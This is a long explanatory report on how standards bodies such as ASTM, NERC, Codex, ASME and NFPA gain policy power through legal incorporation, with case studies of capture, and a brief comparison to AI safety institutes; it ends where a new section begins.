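# What happens when technical standards agencies become AI policymakers

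## How does a standards body come to make policy?

A technical standard is a written specification, test method or management procedure that many parties use in common, such as the dimensions of a screw thread, the strength of a grade of steel or the steps for checking software for flaws. The organisations that write standards include private associations, international federations and government laboratories. Most standards start out voluntary, and companies follow them because customers, insurers or trading partners expect it. However, governments often give a finished standard legal force, and its unelected authors have then in effect written policy. This has happened in electricity, food, building, workplace safety, medicine, accounting and encryption, and since 2023 governments have begun to rely on technical bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) as well.

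The World Trade Organization's 1994 treaty, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, defines a standard as a document from a recognised body with which compliance is not mandatory. A technical regulation covers the same kind of subject and can have identical wording, but compliance with it is mandatory. A standard is therefore voluntary until a law or a contract makes it binding.

Someone must also check whether a product meets the requirements, which is called conformity assessment. The White House budget office (OMB, 2016) counts testing, inspection, certification and a supplier's own declaration as forms of it in Circular A-119, its instructions to federal agencies on the subject. OMB's definition of a standard includes management practices but excludes institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published principles do not qualify.

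### A dresser, from committee draft to legal duty

Children have died when dressers they were climbing tipped over. ASTM International, a private American non-profit that publishes standards for materials and products, has a voluntary stability specification for dressers, F2057. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for household goods, spent more than five years discussing the problem with manufacturers, retailers, consumer groups and independent experts, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023). In November 2022 the agency published a binding rule, due to take effect the following May.

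Congress then intervened with the STURDY Act, which President Biden signed on 29 December 2022. It required CPSC to adopt a voluntary standard in place of its own rule if ASTM or a similar body published a suitable one within 60 days. The tests had to simulate conditions including carpet, loaded drawers, several open drawers and the weight of children up to 60 pounds. ASTM approved a revised specification on 1 February 2023 and published it five days later. On 19 April the commissioners voted 3–1 that it met the Act's criteria. Woodworking Network's *CPSC adopts ASTM tipover rule mandatory federal standard* reported that the dissenter, Richard Trumka Jr., had put forward eleven proposals to defeat or delay the decision, and that his colleagues voted them down. CPSC's own rule never took effect, and the ASTM text became law for dressers made after 1 September 2023.

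CPSC adopted the text without the usual round of public comment. The Act required the commissioners to adopt the standard once they found that it met the criteria, so they reasoned that comments could not change anything of substance. They allowed 30 days for objections, and a significant one would have halted the rule.

Manufacturers must now put dressers through three stability tests, according to CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units*. In the first, the tester opens the drawers, fills them with simulated clothing if more than half the storage space is open, and waits 30 seconds. In the second, the tester pulls at the highest handhold with 10 pounds of force for 10 seconds. In the third, the tester props up the rear legs to imitate carpet and hangs 60 pounds from the drawer or door most likely to tip the dresser over. The manufacturer then certifies that the dresser complies. A CPSC-accepted laboratory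 must test dressers made for children.

Much of this is engineering, but the choice of which units to cover is not. The standard applies only to units with at least 3.2 cubic feet of storage, because that was the smallest volume of any unit at least 27 inches tall known to have been in a fatal accident. CPSC also had data on smaller units that had tipped over without killing anyone. The committee thus based the cutoff on deaths rather than injuries, and CPSC accepted that decision. States may not impose a different requirement for the same hazard, and CPSC may not add to the adopted requirements until after December 2027.

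### Who writes standards

ASTM is a private consensus body. OMB expects such bodies to be open to interested parties and balanced, so that no single interest dominates. They should also provide due process, hear appeals, and decide by general agreement, which need not be unanimous. ASTM earns roughly 70% of its revenue by selling standards.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement laboratory within the US Department of Commerce. It publishes methods and guidance but has almost no power to regulate. Its documents become binding when another part of government orders people to follow them.

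International bodies are less tied to any one government. *Resilience in Technical Standardization* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) describes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as a non-profit association under Swiss law, with one member per country and one vote per member. Some members are government offices and others are private associations. By 2020 ISO had issued 22,913 standards and similar documents. It does not see itself as a rule-maker, but public authorities cite its standards in legislation, and a trade treaty gives them a special status. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body, has a similar position in food.

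Testing institutes and laboratories examine products, and some write no standards. Their influence comes from choosing what to measure and what counts as a pass, which can matter as much as the wording of a specification.

The AI institutes come closest to this last type. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their main work was evaluation, which means structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also did research, worked on standards and cooperated with one another. Critics already worried that they duplicated existing standards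 bodies and that their closeness to AI companies might affect their impartiality. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models but, unlike the three institutes, enforces a law. Names and mandates have since changed. The American institute, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has used the acronym CAISSI since autumn 2026.

### How a voluntary document gains force

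A standards body makes policy most directly when a law or regulation cites one of its standards, which makes the standard binding without reprinting it. This is called incorporation by reference. In August 2026, NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* listed 8,463 different standards in US federal regulations, under 20,071 records. It leaves out some large categories, such as aircraft airworthiness directives. States and cities add more standards through building and electrical codes.

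A standard incorporated into regulation normally stays fixed at the edition the regulator cited. Congress has relaxed this rule for some infant products. As CPSC (2026) described in a notice on crib mattresses, if ASTM revises one of those standards and notifies CPSC, the revision becomes binding 180 days later unless the agency rejects it or sets a later date. But ASTM revised its standard for child safety gates in 2023 without notifying the agency, so the old edition remained the law, as CPSC explained in a later rule.

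When a rule cites a private standard, the public may not be able to read it for free. Federal agencies must ensure that the standards they incorporate are "reasonably available", but they don't have to make them free. Anyone can read the dresser standard on ASTM's website, but the rule also requires an anti-tip device that meets a companion standard, which manufacturers still have to buy. US courts have disagreed for decades about whether a standard keeps its copyright once it becomes law. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) explains that a federal appeals court held in 2002 that model building codes enter the public domain when they are adopted, while two others had earlier ruled that adoption does not automatically end copyright. Recent judges have mostly avoided that question and asked whether republishing the text is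 fair use, the exception in copyright law for certain kinds of copying. LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an appeals court found that a company called UpCodes was probably entitled to post ten ASTM standards cited in the International Building Code. ASTM had already replaced nine of the ten with newer editions. The ruling was preliminary, and the judges accepted that unlimited copying could weaken ASTM's ability to write new standards if it cost ASTM enough.

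European law often relies on a presumption of conformity. Legislators set broad requirements, and the European Commission asks the European standards committees to fill in the technical detail. A product that meets the resulting harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with those requirements. The standard is voluntary on paper, but a company that doesn't follow it must show compliance by its own means, which is usually slower and less certain. The EU's AI Act uses the same approach.

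Under delegation, a legislature lets a specialised body draft rules that bind an industry once a public regulator approves them. In the American electricity grid, for example, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards and a federal commission approves them. The regulator can reject the rules but usually does not write them.

Trade law also gives ISO's choices a weight that its founders did not arrange. Under the WTO treaty, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If the rules follow the standard and serve an aim that the treaty names, such as health or safety, other members must presume that they create no unnecessary obstacle to trade, though members may try to prove otherwise. The treaty does not require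 any country to regulate, but one that does so and departs from the standard may have to justify itself to its trading partners.

Governments can also bind their suppliers without new legislation. In May 2021 an executive order by President Biden instructed NIST to issue guidance on software security. In September 2022 OMB told agencies to obtain written declarations from software producers that they followed secure practices. OMB has since dropped the requirement and left agencies to judge the risk themselves, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*. The Pentagon's requirements are firmer because its cybersecurity regulation for contractors cites NIST publications, which are listed in the Department of Defense's *Incorporation by reference* provision.

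The last route is through the courts, often long after the standard was written. In a negligence case, a judge or jury must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is a convenient measure, though not a conclusive one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found tug owners at fault for the loss of barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, even though most of the trade did without them. Still, a company that ignored a well-known standard has to explain why.

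The routes differ most in how hard they are to undo. OMB withdrew the software declarations with a memorandum. Ending the dresser rule would take a new regulation or an Act of Congress, and the trade presumption rests on a treaty with well over a hundred parties. A standards body can hold substantial power without any formal mandate, and how secure that power is depends on the instrument that grants it.

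### The American preference for outside standards

In the United States this is deliberate policy. Section 12(d) of the U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1995) directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, and to consult those bodies and take part in their work when that serves the public interest. An agency may use something else if an outside standard would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but its head must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget, which reports the explanations to Congress. The Act, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, continued a 1980s policy that was turning the executive branch from a developer of its own standards into what the Department of Energy's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* calls "a customer of external standards".

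Circular A-119 tells agencies how to apply this policy. Its 2016 revision gives three main reasons for the preference: the government saves the cost of writing its own standards, industry gains an incentive to write useful ones, and agencies can draw on private expertise. The exception for "impractical" standards is wide, covering any that fail to meet the agency's needs or are more burdensome or less useful than an alternative. An agency can therefore refuse an outside standard, but one without the staff or the will to do so will find it easier to accept what a committee offers than to write its own text and defend the choice.

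The Circular also makes a distinction that matters for AI. Mainly empirical standards for units, terms and methods of measurement ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that "embody factors that are less objective". The dresser rule contains both kinds. How to apply a 10-pound pull is a measurement question, but deciding to leave out small units means weighing injuries against the reach of the rule. Both appear in one document with one approval, so a reader has to look carefully to tell them apart.

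### How to judge the record

Four tests help in comparing cases: capture, legitimacy, technical quality and speed.

Capture occurs when a body's decisions are steered towards the interests of a group it should oversee, or of another powerful party, and against its public purpose. Having industry members on a committee does not prove capture, since the committee needs people who know the product. Better evidence would be a standard weaker than the body's own data supported, a change of position after pressure or payment, or votes that one interest controlled. A decision that seriously harmed the dominant interest would be evidence against capture. For dressers, the furniture manufacturers' association and the campaign group Parents Against Tip-overs wrote jointly to CPSC in favour of the ASTM standard. Their joint support is evidence against simple industry control, but it does not settle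 whether the tests are strict enough, which was the dissenting commissioner's complaint.

Legitimacy means the reasons those bound by a rule accept it. They may accept it because they or their representatives took part in making it, because the process was fair, or because the rule works. OMB's criteria for a consensus body mainly cover participation and process, which are fairly easy to check by looking at membership fees, public drafts, replies to objections, whether there is a working appeals process, and whether the final text is free to access. Court challenges and widespread refusal to comply are signs that a rule's legitimacy is in doubt.

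A standard's technical quality depends on whether its content is right and does its job. Agreement among experts is weak evidence of this, because a committee can agree on a mistake. Stronger evidence comes from independently repeated tests, errors found after publication, and accident rates before and after a rule took effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

Speed can mean the time from when a need becomes clear to the first binding version, or the time from the discovery of a defect to its correction in law. ASTM's dresser standard gained legal force seven months after approval, but five years of discussion came first. The superseded editions in the UpCodes case show that correction can be slow, although an old edition is not always worse than a new one. A body can be quick to produce a first version and slow to correct it, or the reverse. It can also move faster by consulting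 fewer people, but it loses legitimacy as a result.

Applying these tests to history runs into a selection problem, because the best-documented cases are often scandals. Lawsuits, parliamentary inquiries and leaks produce memos, testimony and sworn dates, while a standard that works quietly for thirty years may leave only a line in NIST's database. A dozen notorious failures among more than eight thousand incorporated standards are therefore very little evidence of how often such arrangements fail. Failures can also be undercounted, since a weak standard that does a little harm to each of many people may never be investigated. Scandals are still good evidence of how failures happen, including who applied pressure, at what stage, and which safeguards failed or held, but because they are poor evidence of frequency, it is sounder to compare a body's failure with its ordinary work under the same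 rules.

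## What changes when voluntary standards become binding?

Two standards bodies can be compared with their own pasts because their standards were voluntary for decades before gaining legal force. Since 2007, NERC, the electricity grid's standards body, has been able to penalise American companies that break its rules. The Codex Alimentarius Commission cannot penalise anyone, but in 1995 a WTO agreement made its food standards a reference point in trade disputes, and governments began to contest them much harder.

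### From blackout to enforceable rules

On 14 August 2003 a blackout across much of the American Midwest and Northeast and Ontario affected an estimated 50 million people. A US-Canadian task force found that several organisations had broken NERC's standards, which nobody could enforce at the time. It recommended making the standards mandatory, with penalties, and correcting some of them. In August 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), until then mainly an economic regulator of utilities, certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006. FERC gives this account of the law's origins in Order 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), which approved the first set of standards.

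Section 215 requires NERC to be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, while giving them a fair say in choosing its directors. NERC must also balance the different interests on its committees and let the public comment on draft standards. It covers its costs through charges spread among electricity users, so unlike ASTM it does not depend on selling its standards, and anyone can read them online. Because NERC is a private organisation, its role raises a constitutional question about how much rule-making Congress can hand over. The law also bars both NERC and FERC from ordering companies to build new power stations or lines.

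### How a grid standard becomes law

The process often starts inside NERC, but FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular problem. FERC did so in July 2026 for data centres and other large computing loads, as Patel (2026) reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*.

A drafting team then writes the text, and a NERC committee authorises its publication for comment. For one recent proposal, a modelling and data standard called MOD-026-2, the committee allowed 45 days for comments, according to a log kept by Texas RE, NERC's regional partner in Texas. Voters had to register in the first 30 days and cast their ballots in the last ten.

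The ballot is unusual because the companies that will have to obey the standard vote on it. NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) lists ten groups of voters, called segments, which include transmission owners, generators, power traders, large and small customers, and government bodies. A standard passes if more than 75% of the registered voters return a ballot and the weighted vote in favour is above two-thirds. To calculate the weighted vote, NERC takes the fraction of votes in favour within each segment and averages these fractions across all the segments that voted (NERC, 2008).

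Suppose only transmission owners and generators voted. If 240 of 250 transmission owners and 5 of 20 generators were in favour, their segments would score 0.96 and 0.25. The average would be 0.605, and the standard would fail even though 245 of the 270 voters supported it. The formula thus prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) adds the principles that no two interests may dominate the process and no single interest may defeat a proposal.

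The second principle holds only for segments acting alone. If all ten segments vote at full weight, one that is unanimously opposed lowers the score to 0.9, which still passes comfortably. Four opposed segments lower it to 0.6, and the standard fails. Companies that generate, carry or sell power make up five of the ten segments, so together they can block any text. Customers and government bodies together have three segments, which is too few to block one.

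A standard that passes goes to NERC's board and then to FERC, which must decide whether it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but may not defer to it on how a standard affects competition. In Order 693, FERC warned that a standard must do more than record agreement around the "lowest common denominator". According to the rehearing order in the Federal Register (2007), FERC can approve the standard, approve it and order changes, ask for more information, or send it back.

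FERC cannot write the standard itself. In *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2012), it rejected a proposed footnote to a planning standard on how the grid must perform after losing a single component. It found the footnote unjust and unreasonable and told NERC to produce a new version through an expedited process. FERC has more control over NERC's internal procedures, because it can propose changes to those on its own initiative.

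Once a standard is in force, NERC can penalise a company after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. NERC must send FERC the record, and the penalty can take effect from the 31st day after it does so. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, but the request does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders it. FERC can uphold, change or cancel the penalty, and can also act against a company directly. The law requires penalties to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of the company's efforts to correct it. Penalties can include limits on what the company may do, as well as fines.

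### What FERC found in the voluntary standards

NERC submitted 107 existing standards in April 2006. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them but ordered significant improvements to 56 of those. It left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. FERC approved only 27 of the 107 without asking for significant changes or more information.

FERC approved standards it considered inadequate because most companies already followed them voluntarily, and rejecting them would have left no enforceable standard in the meantime. It described the changes it wanted but allowed NERC to propose alternatives that worked at least as well. The standards took effect in June 2007, and FERC told NERC to concentrate on the most serious violations until the end of that year.

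Some of the weaknesses came from the standards' origin as voluntary documents. A company can follow a loosely worded recommendation in good faith, but a regulator must be able to say exactly what counts as a violation before punishing one. In November 2006 NERC revised 20 of the standards, mainly by adding measures and levels of non-compliance, without changing the requirements.

The scope of the rules also became a legal question. NERC's definition of the grid generally covered equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more, and its regional organisations could vary it. Congress had used a different term and defined it separately, and FERC concluded that the law covered more than NERC did in practice. An association of rural electric cooperatives objected that Congress had never meant to widen NERC's scope. FERC kept its reading of the law but used NERC's definition for the time being, so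 that companies would know who had to comply. For the first years of binding rules, therefore, companies were subject to federal penalties based on a threshold the industry had chosen for its own purposes.

### Cold weather and slow ballots

NERC and FERC were slow to use the new powers to address a known danger. In February 2011 freezing temperatures disabled power plants in Texas and the Southwest and caused rolling blackouts. Investigators recommended better winter preparation, and NERC responded mainly with voluntary guidance. In February 2021 Winter Storm Uri disabled plants in the same region again, and millions of Texans lost power, many of them for days. That August FERC approved the first enforceable requirements for plants to prepare for cold. NERC could have proposed such requirements at any time in the decade between, and FERC could have ordered it to.

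A review by FERC and NERC found that preparation and coordination had improved during an Arctic cold spell in the winter of 2026. This is encouraging, although both organisations are responsible for the rules. Texas had also passed its own law on winter preparation after Uri, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the federal standards.

Part of the delay in NERC's work comes from the ballots. MOD-026-2 failed one in January 2023 with 26% in favour and another that July with 44%. The drafting team then considered more flexible wording to meet the voters' main concerns. That may have made the text more practical or simply weaker, and we can't tell which from the vote count. Voters also decide on changes to the balloting procedure. RTO Insider's *NERC's Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot* reported that one set of changes passed by 183 votes to 7 on the second attempt.

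FERC approved rules to streamline NERC's standards process in November 2023 (Mann, 2023, *FERC Approves NERC Standards Process Changes*). They were evidently not enough, because by 2025 NERC's board had set up a task force to overhaul the whole process. NERC (2025) explained in a white paper that standards had to keep up with the speed at which new risks to the grid were emerging. The board accepted the task force's recommendations in February 2026. They cover how NERC starts, drafts and ballots standards (Mitchell, *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*), and one is to set priorities twice a year (Mitchell, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*).

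NERC can move faster when FERC insists. The data centre standards passed their final ballot in October 2026, three months after FERC's order (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). The short interval suggests that drafting was already well advanced when the order came. The standards would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). After the ballot, they still needed approval from the board and federal regulators.

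### Codex and the WTO

The UN's food and health agencies founded Codex in 1962. Four decades later it had 163 member states and had issued more than 200 food standards, as well as standards for about 200 pesticides and over 1,000 additives, according to *Changing the Codex* (Veggeland and Borgen, 2002). The study draws on documents, interviews and a Codex session that Veggeland and Borgen attended as observers with the Norwegian delegation.

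Before 1995, they found, a government that disliked a draft standard would usually let it through and then ignore it at home. Members considered it bad form to obstruct the others, and they had little reason to because nobody had to apply the result. This changed in January 1995 with the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement). Like the WTO treaty on technical barriers, it requires governments to start from international standards, but for food safety it names Codex as the source and requires any government that wants stricter rules to justify them scientifically. In November 1995 a Codex official told WTO members that the Commission was no longer a "gentlemen's club".

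The change affected the European Community almost at once. It banned the use of certain growth hormones in cattle, and in 1995 Codex adopted residue limits for such hormones by a narrow majority, with Europe voting against. Europe could have declined to accept the limits under the old system, but under the SPS Agreement only their adoption by Codex mattered. The limits covered five of the six hormones in the trade dispute that the United States brought. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body softened the effect by ruling that a national measure can be "based on" a Codex standard without conforming to it. It still found against the ban, because Europe had not based it on an adequate risk assessment.

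Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate*, argues that Codex standards take away national regulators' discretion even though they are not binding. In 2005 Codex abolished the procedure for governments to give notice that they voluntarily accepted a standard, according to Suppan of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a US advocacy group.

### Who came to the meetings, and what they argued about

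Veggeland and Borgen counted attendance at the Codex committee on general principles, which sets the rules for all the others. In 1989 and 1992 about 20 countries took part, with around 60 delegates. In 2000 and 2001 more than 50 countries sent 193 delegates each time. The Cairns Group, an alliance of agricultural exporters that favours freer trade, increased its delegates even faster, from 9 in 1989 to 50 in 2001. Its members had also begun to agree their positions before Codex meetings.

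The study also reports that diplomats and trade officials were replacing scientists and food safety officials, but its figures support this less strongly. It counts ten delegates from diplomatic services and from trade, finance and foreign ministries in 1989 and 1992, 32 in 2000 and 41 in 2001. If there were ten at each of the early meetings, their share rose from about a sixth to about a fifth, well short of the majority the text describes. The increase is clearer for foreign ministries, which sent no delegates in 1989, one in 1992 and 14 in 2001.

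The evidence from the debates is stronger. At the April 2001 session, members disagreed on whether Codex's principles for analysing risk should also guide national governments, whether regulators could act as a precaution when the science was incomplete, and what factors other than science they could consider. On all three, the United States and the Cairns countries wanted narrow wording and the EU wanted broader wording, the same division as in WTO negotiations. The session settled none of them. The representative of the World Health Organization (WHO) reminded delegates that risk analysis was a health issue with trade implications, not the reverse. Veggeland and Borgen concluded that the SPS Agreement had politicised Codex, and they returned to the subject in a 2005 journal article, *Negotiating international food standards*.

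The same split reappeared over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. An expert committee convened by the UN agencies had proposed residue limits that it judged safe. In 2011 the Commission failed to agree on them, and American trade and agriculture officials complained in a joint statement published by USTR that "political considerations" were clouding the decision. In July 2012 the Commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

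Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for US, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests because it made import bans easier to challenge. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported that EU farm ministers deplored the use of a simple majority and pointed out that the EU prohibited growth promoters altogether. Each side accused the other of putting politics first. The experts' safety finding could not settle the dispute, because much of it was about whether governments may refuse such drugs for other reasons.

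Votes like this are rare. The American Feed Industry Association, which welcomed the result, called it only the third in Codex's 49-year history, according to All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012). USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that the Commission adopted more than 20 new standards at the same session. The disputes over hormones and ractopamine make Codex look more deadlocked than it is.

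### The two bodies on the four tests

Legal force gave outsiders a stronger reason to influence both bodies, but their safeguards against capture differ. At NERC, the companies that must comply with a standard can block it, and the main protection is that the federal regulator, FERC, can demand a better one. FERC used this power in the 56 orders for improvement, but those orders do not prove earlier capture, because NERC had written the texts as voluntary guidance. Codex has no equivalent supervisor. Its expert committees give independent advice, but governments with exports to protect make the decisions. In 2002 Norway, a major fish exporter, chaired the committee on fish, and Switzerland chaired the one on chocolate. Exporters stood to gain from the ractopamine vote, but it is weak evidence of capture because their position matched the experts' advice.

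The two cases differ most in legitimacy. NERC took on formal duties to give notice, hold hearings and balance interests, and a company that loses a ballot can still make its case to FERC. Participation in Codex broadened, but agreement became harder, and a government could now face a trade case over a standard it had voted against. Codex stressed the importance of consensus again after the narrow majorities of the 1990s worried its members, but it still held the ractopamine vote. Lin notes in *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science* that Codex has faced serious criticism of its legitimacy, transparency and accountability as well as its science.

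NERC's standards probably improved technically, because enforcement exposed vague wording and FERC had the authority to insist on corrections. The effect on Codex is less clear. Its standards still had to rest on sound science after 1995, but members are reluctant to reopen a negotiated compromise, and the higher stakes make them more reluctant.

Neither NERC nor Codex became faster. NERC's ballots can take years, and Codex took more than five years on ractopamine. Legal force explains only part of the delay. By 2001, Codex members had been trying to agree on principles for risk analysis for about two decades, so the delays began long before the WTO existed.

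### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

The effect of making the standards binding is hard to isolate, mainly because other things changed at the same time. The 2003 blackout was expensive and embarrassing, so power companies had strong reasons to be more careful whatever the law said. Support for mandatory standards also predated the blackout. U.S. Congress' *HR 312*, a bill from 2001–02, would have allowed NERC to submit its standards to become enforceable. The law that followed came partly from an industry and a Congress already moving in that direction, so it is wrong to attribute every later improvement to it.

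The SPS Agreement took effect alongside the WTO and a wider opening of agricultural trade. From 1996, the mad cow crisis made food safety a major political issue in Europe. Any of these could have brought more diplomats to Codex meetings. The attendance figures cover only four sessions of one committee, none of them between 1992 and 2000, so they cannot show whether the rise began in 1995, earlier or later.

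Outcomes are even harder to compare. Major blackouts are rare, and a decade without one may be luck. Counting violations would not help much, because nobody collected records for penalties before 2007, and a higher number afterwards could reflect closer inspection. For Codex, even the effect on national law is uncertain. *Is Codex Alimentarius All Talk*, a book chapter on how countries take up its standards, notes that researchers had not closely examined Codex's influence on national policy.

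Finally, both organisations had decades of experience, a large stock of finished standards and an established membership before their standards became binding. FERC could approve 83 standards at once because companies were already following most of them. If a new body's standards become binding in its first years, there is no long voluntary period to compare with, and its early standards will have had less testing in voluntary use.

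## How do regulated companies gain control of a standards body?

Private standards depend on company employees, who sit on the committees, supply the test data and draft much of the text. Courts, journalists and a public inquiry have documented four cases in which companies exploited this dependence or were accused of doing so. The companies' actual or alleged influence came through the interpretation of a finished standard, the final vote, the allocation of seats, and the testing laboratory's fees.

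### A reply on official stationery

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit founded in 1880, publishes a boiler code that 46 US states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code requires a heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades with a float that sank as the water fell. A newer company, Hydrolevel, sold a fixed probe with a short time delay, so that brief dips from surging or bubbling water didn't cut off the fuel. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

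Two ASME volunteers then used the code against the new device, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay complied with the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter so that it would draw a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it.

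ASME's staff forwarded the letter, as they did with any such question, to the subcommittee chairman, Hardin, who had helped to write it. He treated his answer as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery on 29 April 1971.

Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. The code did not support this. It required only that the fuel stop by the time the water fell to the lowest visible point on the gauge, and a device with a time delay could meet that requirement if its probe was mounted high enough. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen still told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

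Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. By then James chaired the subcommittee. In June the full committee replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested, and buyers stayed wary. After the Wall Street Journal reported on the affair in 1974, ASME investigated itself, failed to discover James's part in the original letter and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. His part became public only in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage.

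McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and in 1982 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Five justices held that a standards body is liable for what its officers do with its apparent authority, even if they act only to benefit their employers. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

An internal McDonnell & Miller memo suggests that the letter was part of a more systematic effort. In November 1973, an executive who wanted the company to keep James credited its continued success, including a market share above 70%, largely to his skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy. He may have exaggerated in recommending a colleague, but the company evidently valued James for his committee posts as well as his engineering.

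### A packed meeting

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), another private non-profit, revises the National Electrical Code every three years. By the 1980s, 26 states had adopted the code word for word and 19 with amendments, according to a lawyer at the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). In 1978 a company called Carlon proposed that the code permit its plastic tubing, which carries wires through walls and competes with steel conduit. Unless the code permitted the tubing, Carlon could not sell it in most of the country.

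At NFPA, a panel of specialists considers each proposal first, and members can then overturn its decision at the annual meeting. The panel initially rejected the tubing but approved it in December 1979. In response, Allied Tube & Conduit, a steel conduit maker, agreed with other steel companies to recruit new NFPA members who would vote against it. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which the Department of Justice and FTC filed to advise the appeals court. The recruits included employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director.

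NFPA allowed anyone who had been a member for 30 days to vote. At the May 1980 meeting, the steel companies had 230 votes, and Carlon lost by 394 to 390. Without those votes, Carlon would have won by 390 to 164. The steel group made up less than 1% of NFPA's roughly 31,500 members, but only 784 people voted.

Allied broke no specific NFPA rule, and Carlon's appeals to NFPA's Standards Council and board failed. Carlon sued in 1981. A jury found that Allied had "subverted" NFPA's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded $3.8 million, which US antitrust law triples. The trial judge set the verdict aside. US antitrust law generally does not apply to lobbying for legislation, and the judge reasoned that NFPA was like a legislature because governments routinely enacted its code. The appeals court reinstated the verdict, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision 7–2 in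 June 1988, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*.

At oral argument, the justices had struggled to say what Allied had done wrong. One said that people would admire the same tactic as clever politics if it were used in Congress or the Iowa caucuses. Another asked whether phoning existing members in the steel trade and urging them to attend would have been subversion, and Carlon's lawyer said probably not. He argued instead that Allied had used a loophole in the rules to evade NFPA's commitment to consensus.

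Allied may also have been right that the tubing was unsafe. Its lawyer pointed out that the lower courts had found scientific evidence that the tubing was hazardous in a fire. NFPA's directors cited unresolved safety doubts when they refused Carlon an interim amendment, and the 1984 code allowed the tubing only in buildings of up to three storeys. The jury's verdict therefore shows that Allied corrupted the procedure, but not that the resulting code was technically worse.

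NFPA later raised the waiting period before new members can vote to 180 days, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas…(well, not this time)*. This makes last-minute recruitment harder, but turnout can still be small. In June 2026, members voted 128 to 73 on a motion to change the code for fuel stations (NFPA, 2026). The 230 people the steel companies recruited in 1980 would have outnumbered everyone who voted. NERC's ballots resist this tactic better because they average the votes of separate segments, so 230 recruits from one industry could change only that industry's score.

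Organised voting is still normal and usually open. In its *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026), the National Fire Sprinkler Association, a trade body, told its representatives how to vote on each motion. More than 90 of the association's people sit on NFPA committees.

### Seats promised in advance

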